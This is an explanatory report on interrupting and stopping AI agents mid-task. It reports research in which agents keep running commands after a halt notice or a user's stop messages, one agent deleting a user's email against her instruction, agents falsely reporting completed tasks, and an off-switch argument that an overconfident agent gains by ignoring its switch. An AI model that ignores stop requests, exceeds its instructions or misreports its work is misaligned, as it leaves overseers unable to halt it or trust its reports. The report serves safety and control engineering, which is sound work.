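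Munirathinam concludes that agents are less likely to obey a request once they are under way, because they then have a task to finish. The OpenAI models' results fit this. Gemini obeyed more often mid-task than at login, although the gap between 11 and 16 could be chance. GPT-4o-mini obeyed every request to stay out but no request to stop, so a developer who had tested only requests to stay out would have misjudged how it responds to requests to stop.

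The models did respond to the wording of the login notice. Munirathinam tried two milder versions, one asking agents to slow down and one giving only a warning, and no agent withdrew in the 176 trials where it saw one of them. But agents asked to slow down ran as many commands as agents given no notice, and in 100 trials none passed the warning on to its operator.

A claim of permission could also lead an agent to proceed despite the notice. In a smaller experiment, Munirathinam told some agents that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five trials with that claim, but withdrew in all five without it. GPT-4o-mini still withdrew every time, and so did Claude Code, which treated the notice on the server as more authoritative than a statement in its instructions. Going ahead is reasonable if the owner has given permission, but withdrawing is safer if the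 claim is false. A model that receives a stop request must also decide whose instruction to follow.

### Ending the loop from the harness

To fix this, Munirathinam added a small *interceptor* to the harness. It searches every tool result for the first line of the halt notice and, if it finds that line, ends the loop before the model receives the result. This stop is forced for the model but graceful for the harness.

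The test ran six models from four companies, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4.1, on a mock task. Each model received the halt notice directly in 20 trials, and the interceptor was active in another 20.

| | Stopped | Actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides | 28 of 120 | 195 |
| Interceptor ends the loop | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini accounts for 20 of the 28 cooperative stops. The other five models stopped cooperatively eight times in 100 combined trials, and none did so more than five times.

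As Munirathinam points out, the perfect score is guaranteed by the design. Once the interceptor recognises the notice, the code ends the loop, whatever the model might have written. The trials mainly confirm that the code works with six real models, including when a model requests several tool calls at once. In 60 trials without a halt, the interceptor never stopped an agent by mistake.

The interceptor adds little for an operator who already has a stop button, since the button can end the same loop directly. It is more useful to the owner of a database or server, who has no stop button for other people's agents, but it works only if those people have installed it. Anyone who can get the halt line into a tool result could presumably stop the agent too, so a stranger could halt a research agent by putting the line on a web page it reads.

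*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) also found that, without an interceptor, text on a page telling a model to stop works only if the model reads and obeys it.

### Messages that change the task

People interrupt agents more often to change a task than to abandon it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark that measures how well agents handle these changes. It has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Each task has three versions, one where the user later adds a detail, one where they correct a mistake, and one where they retract a requirement.

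The agent first carries out the original request without interruption, and the researchers count its actions. They then replay that run up to a fixed point, 60% of the way through by default, insert the user's message, and let the agent continue. A run succeeds if it satisfies the user's final request.

Retraction is the closest of the three to a stop, because the user is telling the agent not to do something. The counts that Zou and colleagues give for each pair of runs work out as follows:

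| Model | Succeeded after the retraction | Succeeded without receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 of 165 | 50 of 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 of 165 | 43 of 165 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62 of 165 | 29 of 165 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 49 of 165 | 27 of 165 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47 of 165 | 33 of 165 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 32 of 165 | 21 of 165 |

All the models made some use of the message and took fewer actions on average when they received it. The message occasionally did harm. After a retraction, Opus failed six tasks that it had completed without one, and Mistral failed ten.

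The low totals are weaker evidence about how agents handle interruptions than they seem, because an agent can correctly drop the unwanted requirement and then fail because it can't operate the website. Separating failures to handle the interruption from failures to operate the website would require a run in which the agent had the final request from the start.

Zou and colleagues describe a case that is closer to the problem with stopping. A user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. Partway through, the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, an art museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. Such an agent may acknowledge the new instruction but still act on the old one, much as GPT-4o mentioned the halt after finishing the check.

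Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came. Opus did best with late messages, succeeding in 57% of tasks when the message came 80% of the way through and 47% when it came at 20%. They conclude that smaller models do worse the later the message comes, but this needs checking because three of the four rows of results for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's on every website, which looks like a copying error.

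InterruptBench does not measure whether a model will stop when asked. A retraction in the benchmark removes one requirement and leaves the rest of the task in place, so the correct response is always to keep working.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In the Summer Yue incident described earlier, the model may never have received her messages while it was deleting her email, so it may not have ignored her, although it appeared to.

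The press reports, including those in Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware, are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. Futurism's *Safety Last* reports that she had run the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks and called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake". She "killed all the processes on the host" to end the run, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

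Accounts differ on how much damage the agent did. The AI Incident Database records that it "attempted" to delete emails. The agent told Yue it had trashed and archived hundreds. The screenshot Willison describes includes a command to trash every inbox email from before 15 February that was not on a list to keep. The agent very probably did remove emails, but the figure of "hundreds" comes from its own account.

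Two parts of the harness determined how it handled Yue's messages. The first was a list of stop words. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change that followed within days, shows that the old list had six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". The harness also recognised the command "/stop". A word counted only if it was the entire message, so none of Yue's three messages matched. "Stop" alone would have ended the run, but "Stop!" apparently would not have, because the old code did not remove punctuation.

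The second part was the queue for ordinary messages, which probably had a different default in February. The documentation of openskynet, a later copy of OpenClaw's code, still gives the default as "collect", which holds new messages until the current run ends and then combines them into one new turn. If Yue's agent used that setting, the model could not have obeyed her until it had finished with the inbox.

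The agent's apology doesn't settle whether it still had Yue's instruction when it acted. When she asked whether it remembered being told to take no action, it replied that it did and had violated the instruction. This conflicts with Yue's explanation that compaction had removed the instruction. A model asked about its past behaviour writes whatever answer fits the conversation, such as an admission of guilt in reply to an angry question. The harness's log of what it sent to the model, and when, would be much better evidence.

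A list of stop phrases can be awkward to get right. The first version of the repair covered two of Yue's three messages and ignored punctuation at the end. Its tests deliberately treated "do not do that" as ordinary conversation, perhaps because people also say it about a single action. The release notes for the next beta version list that phrase as a stop too. A longer list catches more emergencies but also ends more runs that the user only wanted to correct, which is worth accepting for a tool that can delete email.

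### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI says the core of its document, the Model Spec, is a *chain of command*, which determines which instruction applies when several conflict. The instructions can come from OpenAI, the developer of an application or its user. In agentic work, OpenAI also expects the model to fill in missing details while carefully controlling its side effects in the world.

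A user who starts a task and later types "stop" creates no real conflict under such a scheme, because both instructions come from the same person and the second replaces the first. A halt notice in a command's output is harder, because it comes from a server, and OpenAI does not name servers among its sources of instructions. Developers also want models to ignore instructions that attackers hide in web pages and files, a technique called *prompt injection*. A model that treats text in tool results only as data is safer from these attacks but also misses a genuine halt notice. This may partly explain why the OpenAI models never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, but it can't explain why they kept going when the notice came as a message.

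Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours judgement over strict rules, but it sets firm limits on how Claude may resist being stopped. Claude's *principals* are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow. If an appropriate principal tries to stop Claude from taking or continuing an action, or to pause the model altogether, Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent this, such as lying, sabotage or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Claude may object openly, and it may refuse to take part in a project it finds morally abhorrent.

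Claude is allowed to refuse to act, but not to secretly resist an order to stop. This distinction makes sense because a mistaken refusal usually does less harm than a mistaken action that nobody can halt.

Such norms mostly concern deliberate resistance, and the models in Munirathinam's server check showed none. They didn't lie about the halt or disable anything, but they finished the job before stopping. A model can avoid every form of sabotage on Anthropic's list and still run two more commands after being told to stop. If those commands issue refunds, they affect the customer's account in the same way whether the model was defying the instruction or just finishing its task.

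### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented a theoretical argument, the *off-switch game*, about when an agent has an incentive to let a human decide whether to switch it off. The agent has only an uncertain estimate of U, the value to the human of an action it could take. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Acting is worth U, and being switched off is worth zero. A human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the agent off if it is negative, so waiting is worth whichever of U and zero is larger.

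Suppose the account-closing agent is 60% sure that it has the right customer. Closing the right account is worth 10, and closing the wrong one costs 20. (These numbers are invented.)

| Agent's choice | Right account (60%) | Wrong account (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account now | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human can prevent the bad outcome without losing the good one. In general, the average of the larger of U and zero can never be less than the average of U, or less than zero:

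E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The argument depends on the agent being uncertain and the human being well informed. If the agent were certain that it had the right account, it would gain nothing by waiting. If it were 90% sure, acting would be worth 7 on average. Waiting for a human who decides wrongly 30% of the time would be worth 5.7, so the agent would do better to ignore its off switch. An overconfident agent would make the same calculation with the wrong probabilities. This is a reason to build the stop into the harness, where the agent's confidence can't affect it.

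The game describes how an agent should reason if it is trying to serve the human. GPT-4o may have finished its server check without any such reasoning.

For an agent in the middle of a task, the least plausible assumption is that being switched off has a value of zero. At second 9 of the account closure, the agent has sent the refund but not deleted the duplicate row. Suppose that stopping there has a value of −5, because someone would have to sort out the account. Waiting for the human is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. This is less than before, but still better than acting (−2) or switching off immediately (−5).

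If stopping halfway cost 25, the human should let the agent finish even with the wrong account, because finishing would cost only 20. The cost of stopping doesn't weaken the case for deferring to a well-informed human, but it does change when that human should press the switch. Someone who doesn't know that the refund has already gone out may press it at the wrong moment.

In *Human Control* (2023), Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt set three conditions for safe shutdown. The agent must obey the instruction to shut down, the human must give that instruction when it is needed, and shutting down must not itself cause harm. An agent that obediently stops at second 9 meets the first condition but may still fail the third.

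## What is left behind when an agent is killed in the middle of a task?

Killing an agent can leave a call with an unknown outcome, a half-finished task, a broken conversation record, or gaps in what the agent knows about its own work. Each can happen to the account-closing agent from the earlier example:

| Damage | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown outcome | The kill comes at second 6.5, while the harness is waiting for the payment service's reply |
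| Half-finished task | The kill comes at second 9, when the customer has the refund but still has the duplicate account |
| Broken record | The saved conversation contains the model's call for the refund but no result |
| Lost knowledge | The agent had read that a customer was disputing a charge and decided to leave that account open, but the harness had not saved this |

Killing an agent in the middle of a task can cause several kinds of damage, and each needs its own repair. For example, if an agent is killed while issuing a refund and before deleting a database row, checking with the payment service can show whether the refund went through, but not whether the agent should still delete the row.

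### Unknown outcomes

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested whether idempotency keys can settle an unknown outcome as well as prevent duplicates. Xu crashed a program at chosen moments while it carried out recorded model requests, such as updating a support ticket. In 100 trials, the crash came after the ticket system had made the change but before the program had logged it as complete.

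With idempotency keys and a check of the ticket system on restart, the program resolved all 100 outcomes. Without the check, it never made a change twice, but it left all 100 outcomes unresolved. Simpler versions with neither protection repeated the change in 117 of 200 trials that involved a crash or a repeated request.

Xu also removed the program's action log and the features that depended on it. In all 170 trials where this mattered, the ticket system had changed and the program had no final record of the change. The results were the same on Windows and Linux. With the full set of protections, the program ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version.

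Xu wrote both the program and the ticket system, so the ticket system supported everything the program needed. The trials also replayed recorded requests, so they didn't test what happens when a model words a request differently after a restart.

### Half-finished tasks

A task can be half done even if every call in the log succeeded. An agent that resumes it has to work out what is left to do, and can do further harm in the process.

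In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured what failed code leaves behind in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where agents write code to shop, send email and make payments. They looked for code that had failed after making some of its changes, for example after adding a product to a cart but before ordering it. The code failed because it raised an error, not because anyone had killed the agent, and most of the agents rewrote it and tried again.

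In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. When the cases are weighted to represent all the runs, the estimate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 34%. Of the 30 recoveries, 20 repeated a change, four deleted something unrelated to the task, and six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Some agents emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run began, which a monitor that checks only for repeated calls would miss.

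Most of the models were old, and only 9 of the 200 sampled cases involved a model from 2026. But these agents still had their whole conversation and an error message to work from. An agent restarted after a kill may have neither, so it could do worse.

### Killed Terraform runs

Terraform, a tool made by HashiCorp, creates servers, databases and networks from a written description. It keeps a *state file*, which matches each entry in the description to a real resource. Companies often keep this file in shared storage, and Terraform locks it during a run so that two runs can't change it at once.

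Suppose a coding agent uses Terraform to create a database. The cloud provider creates it, but someone kills the agent's container before Terraform has saved the database's identifier. This can leave two problems:

- *A held lock.* The lock is a record in shared storage, so the kernel can't release it when the process ends. Later runs fail until someone removes the lock, for which Terraform has a "force-unlock" command.
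- *An unrecorded resource.* The database exists and the company is paying for it, but it is missing from the state file. The next run tries to create it again, which either fails because the name is taken or produces a second database.

If a killed agent leaves behind a lock and a database that is missing from the state file, a person can confirm that no run is still active, remove the lock and import the database into the state file. A restarted agent might instead remove a lock that a surviving run still needs, or delete the existing database to free its name.

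Letting the run finish avoids both problems, which is probably why HashiCorp documents a way to do it for tfc-agent, a program that carries out Terraform runs and, despite its name, is not an AI agent. To stop it in Docker without interrupting a run, HashiCorp recommends "docker kill --signal SIGINT", which sends a request to stop and sets no deadline. But "docker stop" by default sends SIGKILL after ten seconds, while creating a database can take several minutes.

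### Broken conversation records

Suppose a model's reply contains three refund calls, and the harness is killed after logging two results. The saved conversation has three calls but only two results. Some model interfaces reject a conversation in which a call has no result, so the restarted harness can't continue until it adds a result for the remaining call.

The simplest repairs are dangerous. Deleting the third call removes the only evidence that a third refund may have gone out, and adding a result that reports a failure encourages the model to try again. Joshi's card on tool calls, T2, requires exactly one result for each call, with a stand-in if the real result is lost. The harness has to match results to calls by identifier, because calls that run at the same time can finish in any order, and matching by position could attach one customer's result to another customer's refund.

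A kill can also leave the last line of the log half written. If the harness then adds its next record to the same line, that record becomes unreadable too. Crewroom avoids this by ending the half-written line before adding the next record, and it skips that line when it reads the log.

### Lost knowledge

A restarted agent has only what the harness saved, so it can lose facts it learned and decisions it made after the last checkpoint. In the disputed-charge example, it might close the account it had decided to leave open. Checking the payment service and the database beforehand would not reveal the problem, because every call has a known outcome and no work is half finished.

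The harness can also lose its own notes. Joshi found that when Crewroom restarted after summarising a long conversation, its list of changed files was empty. An agent relying on that list could overlook its own unfinished edits.

The reason for the stop can also get lost. Joshi warns that a marker meant for crash recovery may remain after a deliberate stop, so that a restart resumes the work someone had halted. An agent stopped because it was closing the wrong accounts would then go back to closing them.

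The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every side effect to the records that justified it. If the agent had worked from a faulty list of duplicates, the company could then find every refund based on that list. Such tools are rare. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any form of rollback.

### Repeated calls after a restart

An ordinary program that restarts from the same saved data runs the same instructions and usually builds the same request, but a model writes the request again and may word it differently. It might give the reason for a refund as "duplicate account" before the kill and "closing second account" after the restart. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that setting the model to always choose its most likely next word doesn't guarantee identical text, because rounding in graphics chips can vary between runs.

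A change in wording can defeat an idempotency key. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key as a *hash*, a short code derived from other data:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The payload is the content of the request. If it includes the reason for the refund, the two requests get different keys, and the payment service may pay twice. The last item is an approximate time, so a long delay before the restart could change the key even if the wording stayed the same.

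Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference number. When they restored the agent to a checkpoint from before a completed transfer, it generated a new reference number and paid again in all 10 trials. It never paid twice in 10 trials without a restore.

An ordinary program that had lost its random key would also have paid twice, so rewording isn't needed to explain this result. The experiment shows that restoring an agent without its record of the transfer is dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often rewording alone would cause a second payment.

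Agents that keep their conversation seem to reliably reuse idempotency keys when they retry a request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports 25,930 trials of nine models on simulated services, in which no agent was killed. In some trials, every service accepted idempotency keys, and a request took effect only after the agent had received a timeout. Agents retried such requests with the original key 432 times, and none of the retries produced a duplicate. In the only two cases where they made up a new key, the action was performed twice.

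Weaker models may do worse even with their conversation intact. In a pilot of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov asked the small model gpt-oss-20b to label each operation with an identifier. The model often gave a repeated operation a new identifier, and the identifiers did not measurably reduce harm. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in which agents generated new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

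The harness can avoid the problem by choosing the key itself. Khan suggests a name such as "refund" followed by the order number, which stays the same however the model words the request. However, a second, legitimate refund on the same order would be refused as a duplicate, although the error would at least be visible.

Keys based on a request's content can also block legitimate repeats. Trofimov and Novikov calculate that such keys would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 cases they would also have matched changes the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it.

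Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, the employee restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. This worked in both trials where the server checked only that the approval was genuine. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected the attempts.

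Users have also reported repeated actions outside experiments. Zheng and colleagues collected complaints about 12 agent frameworks and tools, including CrewAI resending emails and the workflow tool n8n charging customers again on a retry. Not all of these followed a stop. In the two Cursor cases described earlier, though, users reported that pressing stop had destroyed their work.

### Rules for recovery

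Joshi's card S1 sets out what a harness should do so that it can recover from a kill:

| Rule | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| Log a call with side effects before running it, and log its result before showing it | Tested |
| After a kill, keep the log readable, close the open turn and give every call one result, or refuse to continue until a person resolves the unknown outcome | Tested |
| Skip a torn last line without losing any complete record | Believed |
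| Label a call that never started as "not run" | False after a crash |

Logging each tool call before sending it applies write-ahead logging, a method databases use. If the agent is killed after logging a refund but before sending it, the log contains an entry for a refund that never went out, which someone can check. Logging results before showing them ensures that the restarted agent has a record of any refund a person was told had succeeded.

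When a call's real result is missing from the conversation, the model receives a stand-in result that reads "outcome unknown, check before repeating". This wording doesn't imply that the call succeeded or failed.

Joshi tested the first two rules by killing Crewroom before, during and after a tool call, and after the second of three results. Joshi also resumed the session after each of the three kills described earlier, which happened during a 30-second command. Each time, the call was in the log and the next request to the model described the outcome as unknown. Crewroom passes its records to the kernel but doesn't force them onto the disk, so these tests don't show whether the records would survive a power cut.

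The last rule fails because, after a crash, Crewroom also describes calls that never started as having an unknown outcome. This is safe but creates unnecessary checks. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running agents that avoids some of these checks by recording more stages. If the system didn't record an intention to make a call, it never sent the call. If it recorded the intention but can prove that sending never began, it can abandon the call. In every other case the outcome stays unknown, because a process dying is never evidence that a call didn't run.

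Joshi's tests used a scripted program in place of the model, so they show that the warning reached the model's input, but not that a real model would follow it. Li's trials suggest that strong models often would. When a service had made a change but its reply was lost, the six strongest models usually checked before retrying and repeated the change in only 0.5% of trials. Li had told the models to perform each action exactly once, and weaker models in particular made more duplicates without that instruction.

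Checking for the change works badly if the original request is still on its way. In trials where the request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same six models duplicated the action 56% of the time. They found no change and sent the request again before the original arrived.

Waiting helps if the maximum delay is known. When Li made the harness wait two minutes before checking, 99% of the trials with a 90-second delay ended with the action done exactly once, compared with 39% without the wait. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour's wait raised the share only to 84%. An agent that someone restarts the next morning has probably waited long enough, but one that restarts automatically within seconds has not.

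### What the tools can tell a restarted agent

Wang (2026) argues in *Callability Is Not Operability* that a better model can't always solve this problem, because after a lost reply the agent may receive the same information whether the refund succeeded or failed. A service can help by revealing what happened, or by offering an action that is safe in both cases, such as a retry with an idempotency key.

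Wang tested this by keeping the task, starting data, fault and model the same and changing only what the tools offered the agent. The models were Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. To simulate a lost reply, a service made the change and generated a reply, which the test program then dropped. The results for the three models together were:

| Fault | What the better tools offered | Improvement, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
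|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupted call | A way to resume the same call | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| Loss of the process's own state | State stored outside the process | 100 more recoveries | 100 to 100 |
| Reply lost after the change | Protection against repeats | 56.9 fewer duplicates | 37.5 to 76.4 |
| Outdated data or withdrawn permission | Checks before making the change | 50.0 fewer unsafe changes | 30.6 to 68.1 |
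| False report of the result | A check of the actual result | 27.8 fewer wrong final reports | 18.1 to 37.5 |

Of these faults, losing the process's own state is the closest to a kill. The design nearly guaranteed the 100-point result for that fault, because an agent without stored state had nothing to resume from. The result for lost replies is more informative, since a careful model could have avoided some duplicates without help. The benefit with lost replies was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other two models.

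Wang repeated the safety tests with a database that stored its data permanently. The weaker tools led to nine duplicates and three unsafe changes, and the better tools led to none. Wang triggered every fault deliberately, so the figures show how much the tools help when a fault occurs, not how often faults occur.

Checking the actual result reduced wrong final reports by 48 points for DeepSeek and 35 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided the false claims. In a further test where only part of a task had succeeded, checking raised the accuracy of final reports by 52 points across the three models.

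An agent's report is a poor way to find out what it left behind. In Li's main experiment, agents that had duplicated an action still reported the task as completed 90% of the time, and in 80% of cases they also listed nothing as uncertain. After a restart, the operator of the account-closing agent should compare the agent's log with the payment service's list of refunds, even if the agent reports that every account is closed.

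## Does stopping the agent stop what it has started?

Comparing a killed agent's log with a payment service's records shows what the agent has already done. But an agent can also start work that takes effect later. The account-closing agent might hand ten accounts to a sub-agent, schedule a nightly search for new duplicates, or leave refunds in a queue. Killing the harness doesn't necessarily stop any of these.

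*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels an agent's task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and checks that its process has ended. However, the agent had already put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. A worker on another machine can still read the message and complete the reservation.

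### What can outlive the agent

| What the agent started | Why it may continue | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Child process | It can become an orphan | Kill its process group or container |
| Sub-agent | It may run in another process or on another machine | Stop it separately, or use a stop that reaches sub-agents |
| Scheduled job | Another program starts it later | Delete it from the schedule |
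| Queued request | A remote service already holds it | Cancel it there, or make the receiver refuse it |
| Credential | Services still accept it | Revoke it or let it expire |
| Model request | The provider's processors are working on it | Abort it on the provider's server |

Scheduled jobs are easy to miss because they aren't running when the operator looks. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw, for example, which connects models to scheduling and persistent memory. If an agent has scheduled a search to run at 2 a.m., accounts may start closing again that night even if the operator killed every process at noon. The operator therefore has to check the schedule as well as the list of processes.

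### Sub-agents

Stopping an agent does not stop the other agents it has given work to, according to Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School. His March 2026 review for the school's CodeX blog, *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, criticises a prominent guide from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity on managing the risks of agents. The guide recommends automatic emergency shutdowns, with manual shutdown as a last resort. Kahana objects that it treats shutdown as ending a single entity, when the agent may already have given tasks and API keys (passwords for programs) to other agents.

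Kahana would replace the single switch with several controls: a kill switch that also saves the agent's state, a way to revert its changes and isolate it, protection for messages between agents, and limits on how much an agent can do. The limits would help even if the switch failed, because an agent that can issue only ten refunds an hour can't leave hundreds behind. But the review reports no tests of these controls, and Kahana doesn't explain which of them would revoke the API keys.

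Kahana's objection doesn't apply to every framework. Google's kit passes a cancellation to sub-agents, Eino does so with its recursive option, and Restate can cancel or kill a whole tree of calls. In many frameworks, though, the parent's process has to pass the cancellation on. If SIGKILL ends that process, the code that would have notified the sub-agents never runs. Restate is less vulnerable to this because a separate server keeps track of the tree.

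*When Child Inherits* (2026) sets out a default rule that only a sub-agent's direct parent or the main agent may terminate it. If neither is still running, no remaining agent has permission to stop the sub-agent, so the operator needs a separate way to do it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats a sub-agent that keeps running after its parent stops as a sign that an organisation isn't keeping track of its agents, and recommends passing the parent's stop down to its sub-agents. It also recommends giving each sub-agent narrower permissions than its parent and checking those permissions again before every privileged action. The repeated check helps when the stop never reaches a sub-agent, because its next attempt to issue a refund, for example, will still fail.

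### Withdrawing authority first

When a stopped agent leaves processes running, it is safer to withdraw their authority before trying to find and kill each one. Some may be on machines that don't respond, and any that survive can start new work in the meantime. Without authority, the processes still cost money to run, but nothing they do takes effect, so they can't issue refunds, for example. The operator can then reclaim their memory and other resources.

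The usual method is to give each run of the agent an *epoch*, a number that increases with every new run. Every worker attaches its run's epoch to its requests, and the receiver rejects any request with an epoch below the current one. Engineers also call this number a *fencing token*.

Suppose all of a company's refunds pass through its own payment gateway, and the account-closing agent is running in epoch 7. (The timings are invented.)

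| Second | Event | Current epoch at the gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A sub-agent queues Ann's refund, marked 7 | 7 | The refund waits in the queue |
| 2 | The operator raises the epoch to 8 | 8 | Epoch 7 loses its authority |
| 3 | The operator kills the harness | 8 | The sub-agent becomes an orphan |
| 5 | A replacement agent sends Ben's refund, marked 8 | 8 | The gateway accepts it |
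| 9 | The queue delivers Ann's refund, marked 7 | 8 | The gateway refuses it |
| 10 | The orphan sends Cara's refund, marked 7 | 8 | The gateway refuses it |

The operator didn't have to find the orphan or empty the queue. If the queue had delivered Ann's refund at second 1, the gateway would have accepted it, and the company would have had to reverse it if it was wrong.

The gateway must compare the numbers at the moment it makes the refund. If the sub-agent made the comparison itself, it could find epoch 7 still current at second 1, freeze, and send the refund at second 10. The workers also shouldn't be able to choose their own epoch number, or a faulty one could write 8. A signed credential that contains the epoch prevents this.

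The gateway also has to receive the new epoch in time. In a simpler design that only stores the highest epoch received in a request, the gateway would keep accepting the old run's requests until the replacement's first request at second 5, or indefinitely if nobody started a replacement. To stop an agent for good, the operator has to send the new epoch to every receiver.

Zhu and Wang tested this difference in a small simulation without real providers. The receiver accepted a late action in the two runs where they only cancelled the task, and in the one where they raised the epoch in a central record without updating the receiver. It refused the late action in both runs where they also updated the receiver, and in two more that involved a restart and a leftover process. The design more or less guarantees these results, but they show that recording the new epoch centrally isn't enough.

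An outside payment service won't check a customer's epochs, so the company has to put its own gateway in front of the service. Khan built one, called SoundGate, which refuses a run's side effects after someone cancels the run. It blocked all the late side effects that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and added about a millisecond to each change. SoundGate protects only against requests that pass through it, so an agent that has the payment service's key and can contact the service directly can still send refunds.

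### Checking that everything has stopped

Some sub-agents work for more than one agent. Suppose one writes emails for both the account-closing agent and a billing agent. Killing it would interrupt the billing, but leaving it alone might let it continue sending closure emails. Zhu and Wang's protocol records which grants of authority could justify each piece of work and which grant the work is using. When the operator withdraws the account-closing agent's authority, work that the billing agent's authority also covers can switch to that authority in a single operation, and the rest of the work ends.

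Unfinished work can also go undetected while messages are in transit. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. The protocol therefore matches every message sent between services with a record of what happened to it.

The check has three results: the old authority can have no further effect, something is still live, or the evidence is insufficient. If a service doesn't answer, the result is "insufficient", however long the operator has waited. This is stricter than a dashboard that displays "stopped" after a timeout. Even if the old authority can have no further effect, some processes may still be running, and refunds already made may not have been reversed.

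### Work on the model provider's processors

Aborting a model request doesn't instantly remove it from the provider's server. The graphics chips may have to finish the piece of work they have started, and the server may already have queued some *tokens* (the word fragments that models produce) for delivery.

In *Serving a Revisable World*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) measured both effects in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. After ordinary aborts in 18 trials, 170 tokens from the old runs still reached the program reading the output, or about nine per trial. In a test with a long prompt, a replacement request waited 3.21 seconds because the server was still processing the old one.

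A few extra words on a screen rarely matter, but nine tokens might be enough to complete a tool call, which the harness could then run. A well-designed harness discards anything that arrives from a request it has aborted. The delay happens on the server, so it is harder for the harness to avoid.

Zhang and colleagues' system, RETIRE, uses epochs inside the model server. They designed it for replacing a run, for example when a user tells a coding agent to change its plan. The old and new prompts often begin with the same text, such as the contents of a code repository. The server keeps intermediate results for text it has processed, known as the *KV cache*, and the new run can reuse them if they are complete. RETIRE has five stages:

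1. *Advance* raises the epoch, and the server stops delivering output from the old run.
2. *Fence* starts no more work for the old run and brings its current work to a point where it can no longer change the shared results.
3. *Align* finds the opening text that both runs share and checks that the stored results for it are complete and compatible.
4. *Resume* starts the new run from those results.
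5. *Reclaim* frees the old run's remaining memory once nothing is using it.

Reclaiming memory comes last so the new run doesn't have to wait for it. When someone stops an agent for good, there is no new run, so Align and Resume are unnecessary.

With RETIRE, no old tokens reached the reader. For the long prompt, shutting off the old work took 0.13 seconds, down from 3.21. In a separate comparison, the new run produced its first token a median of 17.1% sooner than after an ordinary abort and a fresh start. Stopping the old work faster gave a 5.6% improvement on its own, and reusing stored results gave 10.3%.

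The improvement was much larger when interruptions came close together. Zhang and colleagues took a month of records from a coding agent, which contained 751 interruptions followed by a new task. They replayed the timing of the busiest two minutes, which had 24 interruptions in three bursts of eight.

| Replay of the busiest two minutes | Ordinary abort | RETIRE |
|---|---|---|
| Old tokens delivered | 40,499 | 0 |
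| Final replacements that produced output | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Useful tokens per second | 9.8 | 54.0 |

With ordinary aborts, as many as 22 abandoned runs were active at once, and they took processing time from the runs that users still wanted. The test covered the worst stretch of the month and used artificial prompts, so most users would notice a smaller difference. When nobody interrupted, RETIRE slowed text generation by about 1%. It also brought no gain when vLLM's ordinary cache still held all the shared text. Most timing tests had only three to five repetitions.

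RETIRE leaves tool calls to the harness. It can prevent an abandoned run from requesting another refund, but it can't stop a refund that the harness has already sent.

### Revoking credentials

Agents usually prove their authority to outside services with a credential, such as an API key or an access token. Revoking the credential has much the same effect as raising the epoch, and the company doesn't need its own gateway to do it.

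The delay depends on how each service checks the credential. If the service checks with the issuer on every request, revocation takes effect at the next one. Some services cache the issuer's response for a few minutes and continue accepting the credential until they check again. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. If a token lasts an hour and the operator revokes it after ten minutes, such a service will accept it for another 50 minutes, long enough for the agent to close 187 more accounts at 16 seconds each.

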